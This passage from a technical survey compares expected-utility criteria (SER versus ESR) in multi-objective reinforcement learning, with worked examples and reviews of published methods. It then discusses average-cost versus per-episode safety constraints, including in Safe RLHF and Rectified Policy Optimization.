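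The gap between the time trade-off and the standard gamble isn't always large. *The time horizon matters* asked 101 people about a mild, a moderate and a severe health state lasting 10 years. The average scores were 0.84, 0.74 and 0.39 with the time trade-off, and 0.86, 0.77 and 0.44 with the standard gamble. Using each person's remaining life expectancy instead of 10 years lowered the scores by 0.01 to 0.08, so the time horizon mattered about as much as the method.

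The standard gamble can also overstate utility. The thyroid study suggests that people overestimate small probabilities, which would make them demand a very high p before risking death. The gamble also overstates utility for somebody who follows Buchak's theory and gives extra weight to bad results. If their risk function is r(p) = p², an answer of 0.90 corresponds to a utility of 0.81. A designer who wants to use ESR should therefore also ask about gambles with moderate probabilities and check whether the answers agree.

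The answers also depend on whom the designer asks. Morimoto and Fukui note that patients who had the disease in question gave significantly higher scores than healthy volunteers. A utility function fitted to medical students' answers may therefore poorly reflect what patients want.

### What users see in multi-objective reinforcement learning

Once a designer has computed a set of policies, the user needs a way to choose between them. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for this. The user compares two policies, the software picks another that might be better, and this repeats until the user is satisfied. Alternatively, the user can insert each new policy into a ranked list or sort the policies into groups. The software models the utility function with a Gaussian process, a statistical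 method that estimates a function from few data points and tracks the uncertainty of the estimate.

With simulated users, ranking generally led to better policies than pairwise comparison. Zintgraf and colleagues then asked 50 people recruited online to choose between job offers, which differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. The participants preferred ranking, but all the methods led to jobs of similar quality.

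The researchers also tried the method with the city of Amsterdam. They simulated two hours of rush hour in a busy area ten times for each of 256 traffic signal settings and averaged the ten runs. The 11 objectives were delays and queue lengths for different directions and types of traffic. After the researchers removed the dominated settings, two experts chose among the remaining 75. The experts arrived at the same setting by ranking but at different ones by pairwise comparison.

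The experts saw averages, which hide how much the delays varied between runs, so their answers fit SER. To get answers that fit ESR, the researchers could have shown them all ten results they had for each setting. They would also have had to keep some of the dominated settings, because a setting with worse averages can still be the best under ESR, as with treatment C in the medical example.

Zintgraf and colleagues ask only which policy the user prefers, not how strongly, because they regard human preferences as ordinal. Under SER, this loses no needed information. But the curvature of the function that the Gaussian process produces comes from its smoothness assumptions and its model of the user's errors. The model assumes errors of the same typical size everywhere on the utility scale, so it treats two policies as close in utility if the user judges them inconsistently. An ESR designer who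 reused this function would treat the user's inconsistency as their attitude to risk.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, ask an expert to compare single episodes instead. The expert sees two trajectories, such as a fast drive and a safe one, and can prefer either, call them equivalent, or call them incomparable. Earlier methods usually discard "incomparable" answers, but Drago and colleagues use them as evidence that the objectives conflict, and learn a separate utility for each objective.

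This is closer to ESR because the expert judges complete outcomes. But both outcomes are certain, so the answers still contain no information about risk. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual one for such comparisons, a utility difference of 1 means that the expert picks the better option 73% of the time, so here too the scale comes from how consistently people choose. Drago and colleagues then propose finding the policies with standard multi-objective methods, which usually compare average returns, so a designer could ask about single episodes and still end up with SER.

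If the utility is a weighted sum, SER and ESR agree, so the questions used to elicit it don't have to match the criterion. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) assumes that people compare policies by a weighted sum of their average returns, while *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has them compare trajectory segments under stated weights. If people's preferences are nonlinear, their answers about averages and about episodes will conflict, and a linear model can't fit both.

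To learn a utility function for ESR, the designer has to show users distributions, such as ten typical results of each policy side by side. Users' choices between these sets reveal the curvature of their utility functions. If a user's utility is some power of the product, and the user prefers b to a for a single run, that power must be below about 0.31. The designer therefore needs each policy's distribution of returns, and *LEMUR* (2026) points to "distributional" multi-objective methods that learn these distributions instead of averages.

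### Adjusting for risk before or after combining the objectives

So far, only the curvature of u has expressed the user's attitude to risk. A designer can also express it by replacing the expected value with a more cautious summary, such as the worst case or a low percentile. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, study whether to apply this summary to each objective before combining them or to the combined score. When the summary is the expected value, the first option is SER and the second is ESR.

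Their advice resembles Roijers and colleagues' rule of thumb. The designer should adjust for risk first if the same option will run many times and the user cares about the aggregate. If the option will run only once or the results do not aggregate, the designer should combine the objectives first. The aggregate here can be any summary of the results that the user cares about, not only a sum or an average.

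For example, a user may want to be as close as possible to a target, such as (2, 2). Option a's average outcome is exactly (2, 2) and option b's is 0.14 away, so a is better by the average outcome. But a misses the target by 1.41 in each run, so b is much better for a user who needs to be near the target every time.

The order also matters for worst cases. Suppose a policy gives (3, 1) or (1, 3), and utility is the product of the two objectives. Taking the worst result on each objective first gives (1, 1), an outcome that never occurs, with a utility of 1. Combining the objectives first gives 3, the utility of both possible outcomes. Tu and colleagues also identify combinations for which the order makes no difference, such as worst cases when the utility is the lowest of the rescaled objectives.

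They also point out that adjusting first leaves an ordinary multi-objective problem, which is easy to explain to other people involved in the decision. Combining first requires a function that expresses the user's preferences before the designer can define a robust option. If the user isn't sure of their preferences, the designer may have to keep several such functions and narrow them down later.

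Comparing policies by worst-case utility or a percentile of utility per episode doesn't require the curvature of u. These comparisons depend only on the order of the outcomes, which any increasing transformation of u preserves. In the example with a and b, the 10th percentile favours b under all three formulas. A designer who knows only the value function can therefore still judge single episodes, although a percentile ignores how bad the results below it are.

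### Questions to put to the user

A designer can find out which criterion fits with a few concrete questions, using outcomes from the application in place of the numbers here.

1. *"One policy gives (2, 2) every time. Another gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance. Which would you choose for a single run, and which for a hundred?"* A user who chooses the first policy for one run but hardly cares over a hundred is pooling the results, which fits SER if the runs are independent. A user who firmly prefers the same policy both times is probably judging each run separately, which fits ESR. If they don't care in either case, their utility may be linear.
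2. *"After how many runs would you look back and decide whether things had gone well?"* The answer is the N of the N-episode criterion. If it is small, the designer should still ask about risk.
3. *"Would your answers change if each run affected a different person?"* If so, the designer needs to know who bears the results before using any of the other answers.
4. *"Which of these average results do you prefer?"* For an SER user, this question is enough, and the designer can use the ranking method of Zintgraf and colleagues. The user should know that these are averages and not guaranteed results.
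5. *"What guaranteed result would be exactly as good as an even chance of (3, 3) or (1, 1)?"* This is for ESR users. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) calls such a result the certainty equivalent. An answer of (2.24, 2.24) fits the product, (2, 2) its square root and (1.73, 1.73) its logarithm. Klimack and colleagues got similar results whether they varied the guaranteed result or the probabilities, so the designer can use whichever the user finds easier.
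6. *"And for an even chance of (9, 9) or (3, 3)?"* A user with the logarithm should say (5.20, 5.20), and one with the square root (6, 6). If the two answers point to different formulas, the designer should ask about more points and fit a curve to them.
7. *"Suppose you had only a 10% chance of getting the option you chose, and otherwise got nothing. Would you still choose it over the other one on the same terms?"* Someone who changes their mind violates the independence axiom, as in Allais's example, so ESR can't fit all of their choices.

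## What using the wrong criterion costs

A designer may choose the wrong criterion by misreading a user's answers, or by maximising SER because the available software does. The resulting policy may be nearly as good as the one the right criterion would have produced, or it may never give the user any utility.

### Measuring the loss

Write π_S for the policy with the highest SER and π_E for the policy with the highest ESR. The loss is the best score available under the user's criterion minus the score, under that same criterion, of the policy the designer chose:

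Loss from wrongly using SER = ESR(π_E) − ESR(π_S)

Loss from wrongly using ESR = SER(π_S) − SER(π_E)

In the four-state example, using SER when ESR is the right criterion gives a score of 0 instead of 1, which loses all of the attainable score. Using ESR when SER is the right criterion gives 1 instead of 2.25, a loss of 1.25, or 56%.

Such percentages depend on how the designer writes the utility function. If utility is the square root of the product, the SER scores become 1.5 and 1, and the loss falls from 56% to 33%. Stating the loss in outcomes is safer. A user who pools many episodes gets 1 unit of each objective per episode when they could have had 1.5.

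The two losses are connected. Adding them and rearranging gives

Sum of the losses = [SER(π_S) − ESR(π_S)] − [SER(π_E) − ESR(π_E)]

Each bracket is the gap between one policy's two scores. In the four-state example the gaps are 2.25 and 0, so the losses add up to 2.25. Neither loss can be negative, so neither can exceed the difference between the gaps. If the two gaps are about equal, the choice of criterion hardly matters, however large they are.

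With a concave utility, a policy's SER value is never lower than its ESR value, so the loss from wrongly using SER is at most the gap between the two values for π_S, the SER-optimal policy. A designer who has trained only an SER policy can therefore bound the loss by calculating both values from that policy's stored episodes.

### Fish and wood

Roijers and colleagues describe their feast problem precisely enough to calculate the losses. There are two locations, a river and the woods. The cook starts at the river and spends each step either gathering or walking to the other location. Gathering yields a fish with probability 0.1 at the river and a piece of wood with probability 0.9 in the woods. Utility is the number of fish the cook can grill, which is the smaller of the number of fish and half the number of pieces of wood, rounded down.

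Suppose an afternoon has 100 steps, and a cook tosses a coin to decide whether to spend all of it fishing or all of it gathering wood. The cook gets an average of 5 fish and 44.6 pieces of wood. The utility of this average outcome (SER) is 5, but the average utility per afternoon (ESR) is 0.

A cook who fishes for 81 steps, walks to the woods and gathers wood for the remaining 18 averages 8.1 fish and 16.2 pieces of wood, which gives an SER of 8. For ESR we need the distributions. The number of fish F is binomial with 81 trials and probability 0.1, and the amount of wood W is binomial with 18 trials and probability 0.9. Grilling at least k fish takes k fish and 2k pieces of wood, so

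ESR = Σ P(F ≥ k) · P(W ≥ 2k), for k from 1 to 9

The term for k = 8, for example, is 0.569 × 0.734 = 0.417. The sum is 6.88.

| Policy | Average fish | Average wood | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish all afternoon or gather wood all afternoon, equal chance | 5 | 44.6 | 5 | 0 |
| The same, but fish with 80% chance | 8 | 17.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Fish for 81 steps, then gather wood | 8.1 | 16.2 | 8 | 6.88 |
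| Fish for 76 steps, then gather wood | 7.6 | 20.7 | 7.6 | 7.31 |
| Count the fish, and leave when at most 2.5 gathering steps per fish remain | 7.97 | 17.4 | 7.97 | 7.85 |

The 80% toss and the 81-step timetable tie for the highest possible SER, 8, so a designer who maximises SER might get either one. The cook would then grill either about seven fish on average or none. If the utility didn't round down, a toss with the right odds would have a higher SER than the timetable, 8.17 against 8.1, because it loses a step to walking only on the afternoons devoted to wood.

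The best fixed timetable under ESR has the cook leave the river five steps earlier than the best one under SER. The extra wood guards against a shortage, which would waste fish that took ten steps each to catch. Counting the fish helps more, because the cook can leave early after a lucky start and stay longer after a poor one.

The counting rule may not be the best possible, but no policy can have an ESR above 8.17, the highest average the time allows without rounding. Wrongly using SER therefore loses between 12% and 16% if it leads to the 81-step timetable, and everything if it leads to the toss. The opposite mistake loses little here, since the counting policy has an SER of 7.97, against a maximum of 8.

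### Credit for earlier rewards

The cook's problem shows why expected utility policy gradient (EUPG), the ESR method of Roijers and colleagues, learns from the utility of the whole episode. An ordinary policy-gradient method makes an action more or less likely according to the rewards that follow it. If the cook has caught eight fish and then gathers sixteen pieces of wood, the future rewards are (0, 16), which have a utility of 0, so an ordinary method gives no credit for gathering wood. EUPG uses the utility of (8, 16), which is 8.

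The cook also needs to know how many fish they have caught so far. Suppose five steps remain and the cook is still at the river. If they have two fish, they should walk to the woods at once, and they will grill 1.65 fish on average. If they have none, they should keep fishing for up to two steps, which gives them a 17% chance of grilling one.

Roijers and colleagues tested these two changes to the ordinary method separately and together, averaging the results over 16 runs in each environment. On fish-and-wood, with up to 20,000 episodes of training, giving the policy access to past rewards mattered most. A version that had this access but learned only from the utility of future rewards seemed to improve faster than full EUPG at first, then levelled off, and EUPG slowly overtook it.

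Learning from the utility of the whole return was essential in the random environment, which had four objectives and a utility that included the squares of two of them. Letting the agent see past rewards slowed learning slightly and hardly changed the final result. Roijers and colleagues attribute this to the environment, in which rewards are highly random and every state remains reachable.

The experiment supports the claim that an ESR method needs both changes to be reliable. It doesn't measure how much utility is lost by choosing SER, because all four versions learn from utilities of sampled returns and none maximises the utility of an average. Roijers and colleagues also designed Fish-and-wood to make memory important, and they don't compare the learning curves with a known optimum.

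### Q-learning can miss both criteria

A designer may choose SER deliberately and still get a policy that maximises neither criterion. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, studied this with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future return of each action in each state and picks the action with the best estimate. With several objectives, each estimate is a vector of average returns. To compare actions, the system adds the rewards it expects to have collected so far to each vector and applies the utility function to the sum.

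In their two-step test problem, Space Traders, a ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, choosing a route for each leg. The indirect route is slow and safe, the direct route is faster and succeeds 90% of the time, and teleporting is instant and succeeds 85% of the time. A failure on either leg ends the mission. The user wants the shortest average time with at least 88% of missions succeeding. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) list the averages for all nine combinations of routes in a preprint of the same title, and the table below shows five of them. The last column adds a calculation for an ESR user, for whom each failed mission is as bad as 100 units of time.

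| Outward leg | Return leg | Missions that succeed | Average time | Average score per mission (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 | −22 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 | −29.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 | −24.5 |
| Indirect | Teleport | 85% | 12 | −27 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 | −23.5 |

Under SER, the best fixed choice is direct out and indirect back. Ding and colleagues trained the standard algorithm 20 times for 20,000 episodes each, and one run ended on this policy. Thirteen runs ended on indirect out and direct back, four on the slow route both ways, and two on indirect out and teleport back.

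The most common result is a policy that takes 37% longer than the best one and succeeds no more often. It is the worse of the two however heavily failure is penalised, so it is wrong under ESR as well. A ship that has reached B has not yet received any reward for success, whichever route it took, so the algorithm chooses the direct route from there, which succeeds 90% of the time and is faster than the indirect one. If the ship also flew out directly, only 81% of missions would succeed, so the algorithm has to choose the slow route out. To find the better policy, it would have to take into account at B the 10% of missions that never got there, because SER depends on all episodes together, but Q-learning chooses using only information from the current episode.

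Ding and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They gave a reward of −1 for each failed mission, so that a ship at B had a record of how risky its outward leg had been. This worked on the original problem, but not when they added an intermediate state that delayed the failure until after the choice of route.
- They had the algorithm estimate the average return of episodes that never reach the current state. This also solved the original problem. When they swapped the flight times of the two legs, so that indirect out and direct back became the best policy, the algorithm still chose the old one in all 20 runs.
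- They had the algorithm commit to a complete policy at the start of each episode. This worked in every version of the problem, with one failure across all the runs. But two states with three actions each give nine policies, while ten such states give 59,049.

These successes also depended on reducing the learning rate to zero during training. With a constant rate, the estimates keep shifting after every lucky or unlucky episode, and committing to a complete policy found the best one in only 14 of 20 runs. The utility's threshold makes this worse, because teleporting out and flying back indirectly succeeds 85% of the time, and overestimating its success by only 0.03 makes it look like the fastest acceptable policy. Errors of that size are common with the learning rate of 0.01 that Ding and colleagues used. When they reduced the rate for the standard algorithm, it became more consistently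 wrong, settling on the slower policy in all 20 runs.

### Methods that learn the whole distribution

Q-learning can also learn the wrong policy when the designer wants ESR. In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, a 2025 workshop paper, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues gave several algorithms a choice between a certain (3, 3) and an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10), with the product as utility. Three ESR methods learned to take the certain payoff, but a version of Q-learning designed to maximise welfare in each episode did not. Both risky payoffs have a utility of 0, but Q-learning probably stores their average, (5, 5), whose product is 25, compared with 9 for the certain payoff.

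Their own method, MO-CDQN, avoids this by storing probabilities instead of an average. For each action, a neural network predicts the probability of each point on a grid of possible future returns. The method adds the rewards collected so far to every point, applies the utility function to each sum, and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities, so the risky action gets a value close to 0.

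In the full version of the paper, with the same title, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026) compared MO-CDQN with EUPG and MOCAC, another ESR method that predicts a distribution. They gave MO-CDQN half as many training steps as the other two and reported median scores over 5 or 11 runs, depending on the task. On fish-and-wood, MO-CDQN found a better policy within 100,000 steps, while MOCAC took more than 200,000 to reach a similar score.

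They also trained a version that learns policies for five utility functions at once and shares experience between them. It had 500,000 steps in total, and the other methods had 100,000 for each function. These are the median ESR scores over five runs when utility was the product of the objectives:

| Method | Fruit Tree (two objectives) | Four-Room (three objectives) |
|---|---|---|
| MOCAC | 10.6 | 0.57 |
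| EUPG | 24.0 | 0.61 |
| MO-CDQN | 24.8 | 10.1 |
| MO-CDQN with shared experience | 36.0 | 24.6 |

The scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 5 for MO-CDQN on both tasks, so its small lead over EUPG on Fruit Tree means little. The differences on Four-Room are much too large to be chance. All four methods optimise for ESR, yet two reached less than 3% of the best score. A weak optimiser can therefore lower the score more than the wrong criterion can, so a designer who gets poor results from an ESR method can't conclude that SER suits the application better.

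The experiments are better evidence for MO-CDQN than its proof of convergence. The proof assumes that the discount factor times K is below one, where K is the steepest slope of the utility function. But scaling the utility function down shrinks K and leaves every ESR preference unchanged. With ever smaller multiples of the same function, the bound would imply that the method converges in a single step, which can't be right in general. The condition also doesn't cover the fish-and-wood utility, because that function has jumps.

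### Evaluations that can't reveal the mistake

Many standard benchmarks can't show that a method maximises the wrong criterion, because they have little or no randomness, and without randomness the two criteria agree. Ding and colleagues point out that the first widely used set of multi-objective benchmarks had three environments without randomness and one with a single random state. MO-Gymnasium, a newer collection, has more randomness, but often only in the starting position.

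Reporting only average returns hides the mistake even when results vary. In the fish-and-wood table, the 80% toss averages 8 fish and 17.8 pieces of wood, and the counting policy averages 7.97 and 17.4. These averages make the toss look slightly better, although a cook using it never grills a fish and a cook using the counting policy grills nearly eight. A test for ESR has to include the average utility per episode, which Chouaki and colleagues report over 100 episodes at a time.

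The designer can also make the mistake before training starts, by applying the utility function to the reward at every step (RSR). A fish without wood has a utility of 0, and so does wood without a fish, so every policy scores 0 and the system has nothing to learn from.

Small differences between published scores may not mean much. *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function* (Peng, Pauwels and Baier, 2025) tested a new ESR method on a 13-step version of fish-and-wood, where it scored about 1.4. MOCAC had also scored about 1.4 in its original paper, but only 1.3 when Peng and colleagues ran it, a difference they think may be due to fine-tuning.

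### What each criterion demands in practice

A policy that maximises ESR usually has to keep track of past rewards after deployment as well as during training. This is easy for fish and wood, but harder if the system measures an objective only at the end of an episode or receives the measurements late.

Methods that store distributions can also need a lot of computation. With 21 grid points per objective, MO-CDQN needs 441 points for two objectives, 9,261 for three and about 4 million for five. On fish-and-wood, Chouaki and colleagues used a coarser grid, with 11 points per objective for up to 20 fish and 100 pieces of wood, so neighbouring points are two fish or ten pieces of wood apart. Their method also needs a fixed list of actions, whereas EUPG and MOCAC can handle continuous ones such as a steering angle.

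SER needs less memory in the fish-and-wood example, where a fixed timetable reaches the maximum of 8. But it may require a randomised policy. In Space Traders, if one ship in five takes the indirect route both ways and the rest go out by teleport and return by the indirect route, exactly 88% of missions succeed and the average time is 11.2. The best policy without randomisation averages 14.5.

Randomising also makes SER easier to optimise. Ding and colleagues note that a designer can learn a set of policies with ordinary weighted sums and then combine them into an SER-optimal mixture. Each policy in the trader's mixture is best for some weights. The direct-out, indirect-back policy is not best for any, because a mixture of the other two can match its success rate in less time. A designer who can't randomise, for example because each customer must get the same service, therefore can't rely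 on weighted sums and needs a method that searches fixed policies directly. For nonlinear utilities in random environments, Ding and colleagues found no such method that was both reliable and practical for large problems. They suggest trying policy-gradient methods, which adjust the whole policy at once.

### When the choice matters little

The choice of criterion matters less when random variation averages out within each episode. In 81 steps of fishing, the catch typically varies by 2.7 around an average of 8.1. In an afternoon a hundred times as long, it would vary by 27 around 810, and a fixed timetable that ignored this variation would lose little. Tossing a coin to choose between a whole afternoon of fishing and a whole afternoon in the woods would still have an ESR of 0, however long the afternoon, so the designer has to check which kind of policy SER has selected.

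A designer can train one policy for each criterion, run both many times, and score each policy's episodes under both criteria. If, under each criterion, the utility lost by using the policy trained for the other is smaller than the differences between repeated training runs, it makes more sense to improve the training than to settle the criterion.

If the losses are large and the designer still isn't sure which criterion is right, they can compare the losses from the two mistakes. In the four-state example, wrongly using SER loses 100% and wrongly using ESR loses 56%, so ESR has the smaller expected loss if it has more than about a 36% chance of being the right criterion. In Space Traders, wrongly using ESR loses more. A user who needs ESR, with a penalty of 100 per failed mission, loses 2.5 units per mission if the designer picks the best fixed policy under SER. A user who needs SER loses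 7.5 if the designer picks the best fixed policy under ESR, because every ship then takes the slow route both ways.

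## Safety limits on average cost and on every episode

The requirement in Space Traders that at least 88% of missions succeed is a limit on an average. Designers often handle safety with such limits, treating one objective as a cost and keeping it below a limit instead of trading it off against the others. They then have to decide whether the limit applies to the average over episodes or to each episode, which is the same choice as between SER and ESR.

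The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the system maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected cost within a limit d. If C is the total cost of one episode, the expected-cost constraint is

E[C] ≤ d

A per-episode constraint limits C itself, either with certainty or with a stated probability:

P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the share of episodes that may exceed the limit, and δ = 0 means that none may.

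A cost limit d can be written as a utility function that is 1 if an episode's cost is within d and 0 otherwise. SER applies this function to the average cost, so a policy scores 1 exactly when it meets the expected-cost constraint. ESR averages the function over episodes, which gives the share of episodes within the limit. A per-episode constraint therefore sets a minimum ESR for this utility function.

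### What an average of 25 allows

Researchers commonly use a cost limit of 25 with the simulated robot tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). In its navigation tasks, a robot incurs a cost at each time step in which it breaks a safety rule, for instance by being in a hazardous area. The table compares hypothetical policies under this limit.

| Cost per episode | Average cost | Meets the average limit? | Episodes within 25 |
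|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in nine episodes out of ten, 200 in the tenth | 20 | Yes | 90% |
| 24 always | 24 | Yes | 100% |
| 26 always | 26 | No | 0% |
| 25 in 99 episodes out of 100, 10,000 in the last | 124.75 | No | 99% |

The first policy passes the limit on average cost even though one episode in ten costs eight times that limit, while a policy that always costs 26 fails. The last policy passes a probabilistic limit that lets 5% of episodes exceed 25, because that limit ignores how far they exceed it.

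If costs are never negative, the strongest guarantee that a limit on average cost can give is Markov's inequality, which states that the probability of an episode's cost being at least a is at most E[C]/a. An average of 25 therefore allows one episode in eight to have a cost of 200, or one in a hundred to have a cost of 2,500. To guarantee through the average alone that at most one episode in a thousand reaches 200, the designer would have to lower the limit to 0.2, which would also rule out a policy with a harmless cost of 1 in every episode.

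Using this freedom can increase the average reward. Suppose a careful policy earns a reward of 40 at no cost, a moderate one earns 45 at a cost of 20, and a reckless one earns 100 at a cost of 200. Under an average cost limit of 25, the best choice is to run the reckless policy in one episode out of eight and the careful one otherwise, for an average reward of 47.5. Under a per-episode limit of 25, the moderate policy is best. The per-episode limit lowers the average reward by 2.5, or about 5%, and prevents the episodes that cost 200.

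### Harms that average out and harms that don't

An average limit suits costs that accumulate across episodes. A factory with an annual cap on emissions can offset a high-emission shift with cleaner ones, and a machine's owner may care only about total wear between services.

Even then, the average has to get close to its long-run value within the accounting period. Suppose the factory runs the first policy in the table for 250 shifts a year, with a cap of 25 units per shift on the annual average. It exceeds the cap in about 9% of years. If the cap applies monthly instead, with 20 shifts a month, the policy exceeds it in about 32% of months. A policy that used the whole budget, with one shift in eight costing 200, would exceed the annual cap in nearly half of all years, and a longer accounting period wouldn't reduce that rate. Since optimisers tend to use the whole budget, a designer with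 a fixed cap should train with a limit somewhat below it.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) class limits on things like wear and resource use as soft constraints, unlike collisions, for which they see no acceptable number. One of their examples of a soft constraint is a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. This example fits a per-episode limit better, because charge left over from yesterday's mission doesn't help a robot that is stranded today. The electricity bill for charging the robot does average out, so the same resource can need both kinds of limit.

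For collisions and other irreversible damage, the cost is often 1 if the event happens in an episode and 0 if it doesn't. The average cost is then the probability of the event, so the expected-cost and probabilistic constraints are the same. An average limit of 0.001 allows a collision in one episode out of a thousand. The constraints differ when the cost counts steps or measures severity, as in the table.

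Limits on average cost and on every episode also agree when the limit is zero, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. Wagner and colleagues use this fact to apply methods for average limits to strict safety. They object to the usual limit of 25 because it permits some unsafe behaviour and because designers end up adjusting it like a training setting. But a zero limit isn't always achievable. Aviation regulators, for example, require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, not impossible. A zero limit is also hard to verify, since a policy with no failures in 100 test episodes could still fail in up to 3% of episodes, at 95% confidence.

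### Why expected cost became the standard

Expected costs add up over time steps in the same way as expected rewards, so designers can use ordinary reinforcement learning with a small addition. The *Lagrangian* method maximises the single reward r − λc, where r is the original reward, c is the cost and λ is a penalty weight. The weight rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. For average limits, under mild conditions, the best penalised score with the right λ equals the best constrained score, a property called *strong duality*.

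Benchmarks reinforced the practice of limiting average cost. *Safety-Gymnasium* defines its constraint by expected cost, and *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library with published results for many algorithms, uses an average cost of 25 as its target for a safe policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of constraint and states that it doesn't guarantee a cost within the limit on every run. Its safety theorem guarantees "with high probability" only that the *average* cost stays within the limit during learning. A designer should check whether the probability in a guarantee applies to the average cost or to the cost of a single run.

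### Tracking the remaining budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, developed a method for keeping every episode within the limit. Leaving out discounting, it works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the system has a safety budget equal to the limit, written as a fraction, so z = 1.
2. After each step, it subtracts that step's cost divided by the limit. With a limit of 25, costs of 10 and 9 leave z = 0.24.
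3. The policy receives z as part of the state, along with its other observations.
4. Once z falls below zero, the system replaces the task reward with a fixed penalty at every remaining step.
5. An ordinary algorithm then maximises this modified reward, with no separate constraint.

The method requires that costs are never negative, so that an overspent budget stays overspent. It tracks the remaining budget, just as the cook in the fish-and-wood problem counted the fish caught so far. A robot with 24% of its budget left can take a shortcut that costs 5, but has to avoid one that might cost 10.

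Sootla and colleagues prove that, if the penalty is infinite and some policy has a finite score, the best policy never exceeds the limit. In practice the penalty is finite and the policy is a neural network, so the guarantee is only approximate. On a pendulum task, three algorithms that include the budget in the state stayed within the limit in all their test runs, while methods that limit average cost exceeded it in some runs. On a harder task, where a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, the algorithms with the budget in the state still exceeded the limit in a few runs. Most of their runs got as much reward as those of a Lagrangian method, but a few got much less and lowered the average.

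Sootla and colleagues used a double-pendulum task with no randomness after the start. Under an average limit, the learned policies prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so costs varied widely even though the average was acceptable. When they removed the budget from the state but kept the penalty, the policy became too cautious, left much of its budget unused and did the task much worse.

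*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also tracks the remaining budget, but intervenes earlier. It calculates whether the budget is enough to finish safely from each state and removes actions that would leave too little. Some algorithms in the *OmniSafe* results have a cost of exactly 25.00 because they use a cruder approach, which stops the episode when the cost passes the limit. This is an option for a warehouse robot, which can stand still, but not for an aircraft in flight.

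### How much reward a per-episode limit costs

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how far standard methods exceed the limit in their worst episodes. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the worst ten, a measure called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). If this average is at most 25, fewer than one episode in ten can exceed 25. The first policy in the table above has a CVaR of 200.

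Tetteh and Fleming tested five algorithms on three navigation tasks, and the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so the results are better evidence that the tasks are hard than that an average limit hides risk. The clearest case of hidden risk came from a different task, in which a robot pushes a box. Their own method met the limit there, with an average cost of 20, but its worst episodes averaged 204. These figures are almost the same as those in the hypothetical example.

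They then tried to bring the worst episodes within the limit in 38 training runs with four kinds of stricter constraint, one of which added the remaining budget to the state. None of the runs succeeded. On the task they studied most, the reward fell towards zero as the constraints tightened, but the worst tenth of episodes still cost more than about 130.

The results were much better in simulated running, where the cost counts the steps in which the robot exceeds a speed limit. The method estimates the distribution of future costs and penalises the worst quarter of it. On three of the four running tasks, it kept the worst tenth of episodes within the cost limit of 25 in every training run, and on the fourth it did so in four runs out of five. It had no consistent disadvantage in reward. On Ant, it earned 2,656, against 2,909 for a Lagrangian method that also kept its worst episodes within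 the limit. On Hopper, it earned 2,877, against 1,164 for the Lagrangian method, which broke the limit.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control the worst episodes only if a policy can often be safe and successful in the same episode. On one navigation task, only 7% of their method's episodes were both. They acknowledge that they can't rule out other differences between running and navigation as the explanation, and most results come from three training runs. A designer can check the share of safe, successful episodes early. If it is very small, a stricter limit will probably stop the robot from doing the task, and changing the task may be better, for example by removing hazards from the route.

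### Safe RLHF: harmlessness on average

Developers of language models face the same choice, with each answer to a prompt as an episode. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

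Dai and colleagues first require every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero, which is a per-episode constraint. They then limit the average cost over prompts and answers instead, because it is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning that every possible answer is safe. They enforce this limit with a Lagrangian method, and an additional setting lets the developer lower the limit below zero.

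Negative costs make this average limit weaker than the one for robots, because Markov's inequality no longer applies. If nineteen answers each have a cost of 0.5 and one has a cost of −10, the average is −0.025, so the model meets the limit although 95% of its answers are harmful.

### Rectified Policy Optimization

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model counts as safe even though the second answer is harmful. The two prompts usually come from different users, so a very cautious answer to one does not help the other, just as very safe treatment of one hospital patient does not help another.

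Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a safe answer counts as 0 however safe it is. The costs in the example become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. This average can be zero only if every answer is safe. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. The method separates the safe answers from the unsafe ones.
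3. It trains the model for helpfulness alone on the safe answers, and for helpfulness minus λ times the cost on the unsafe ones.
4. It raises λ in proportion to the average of max(C, 0), up to a maximum.

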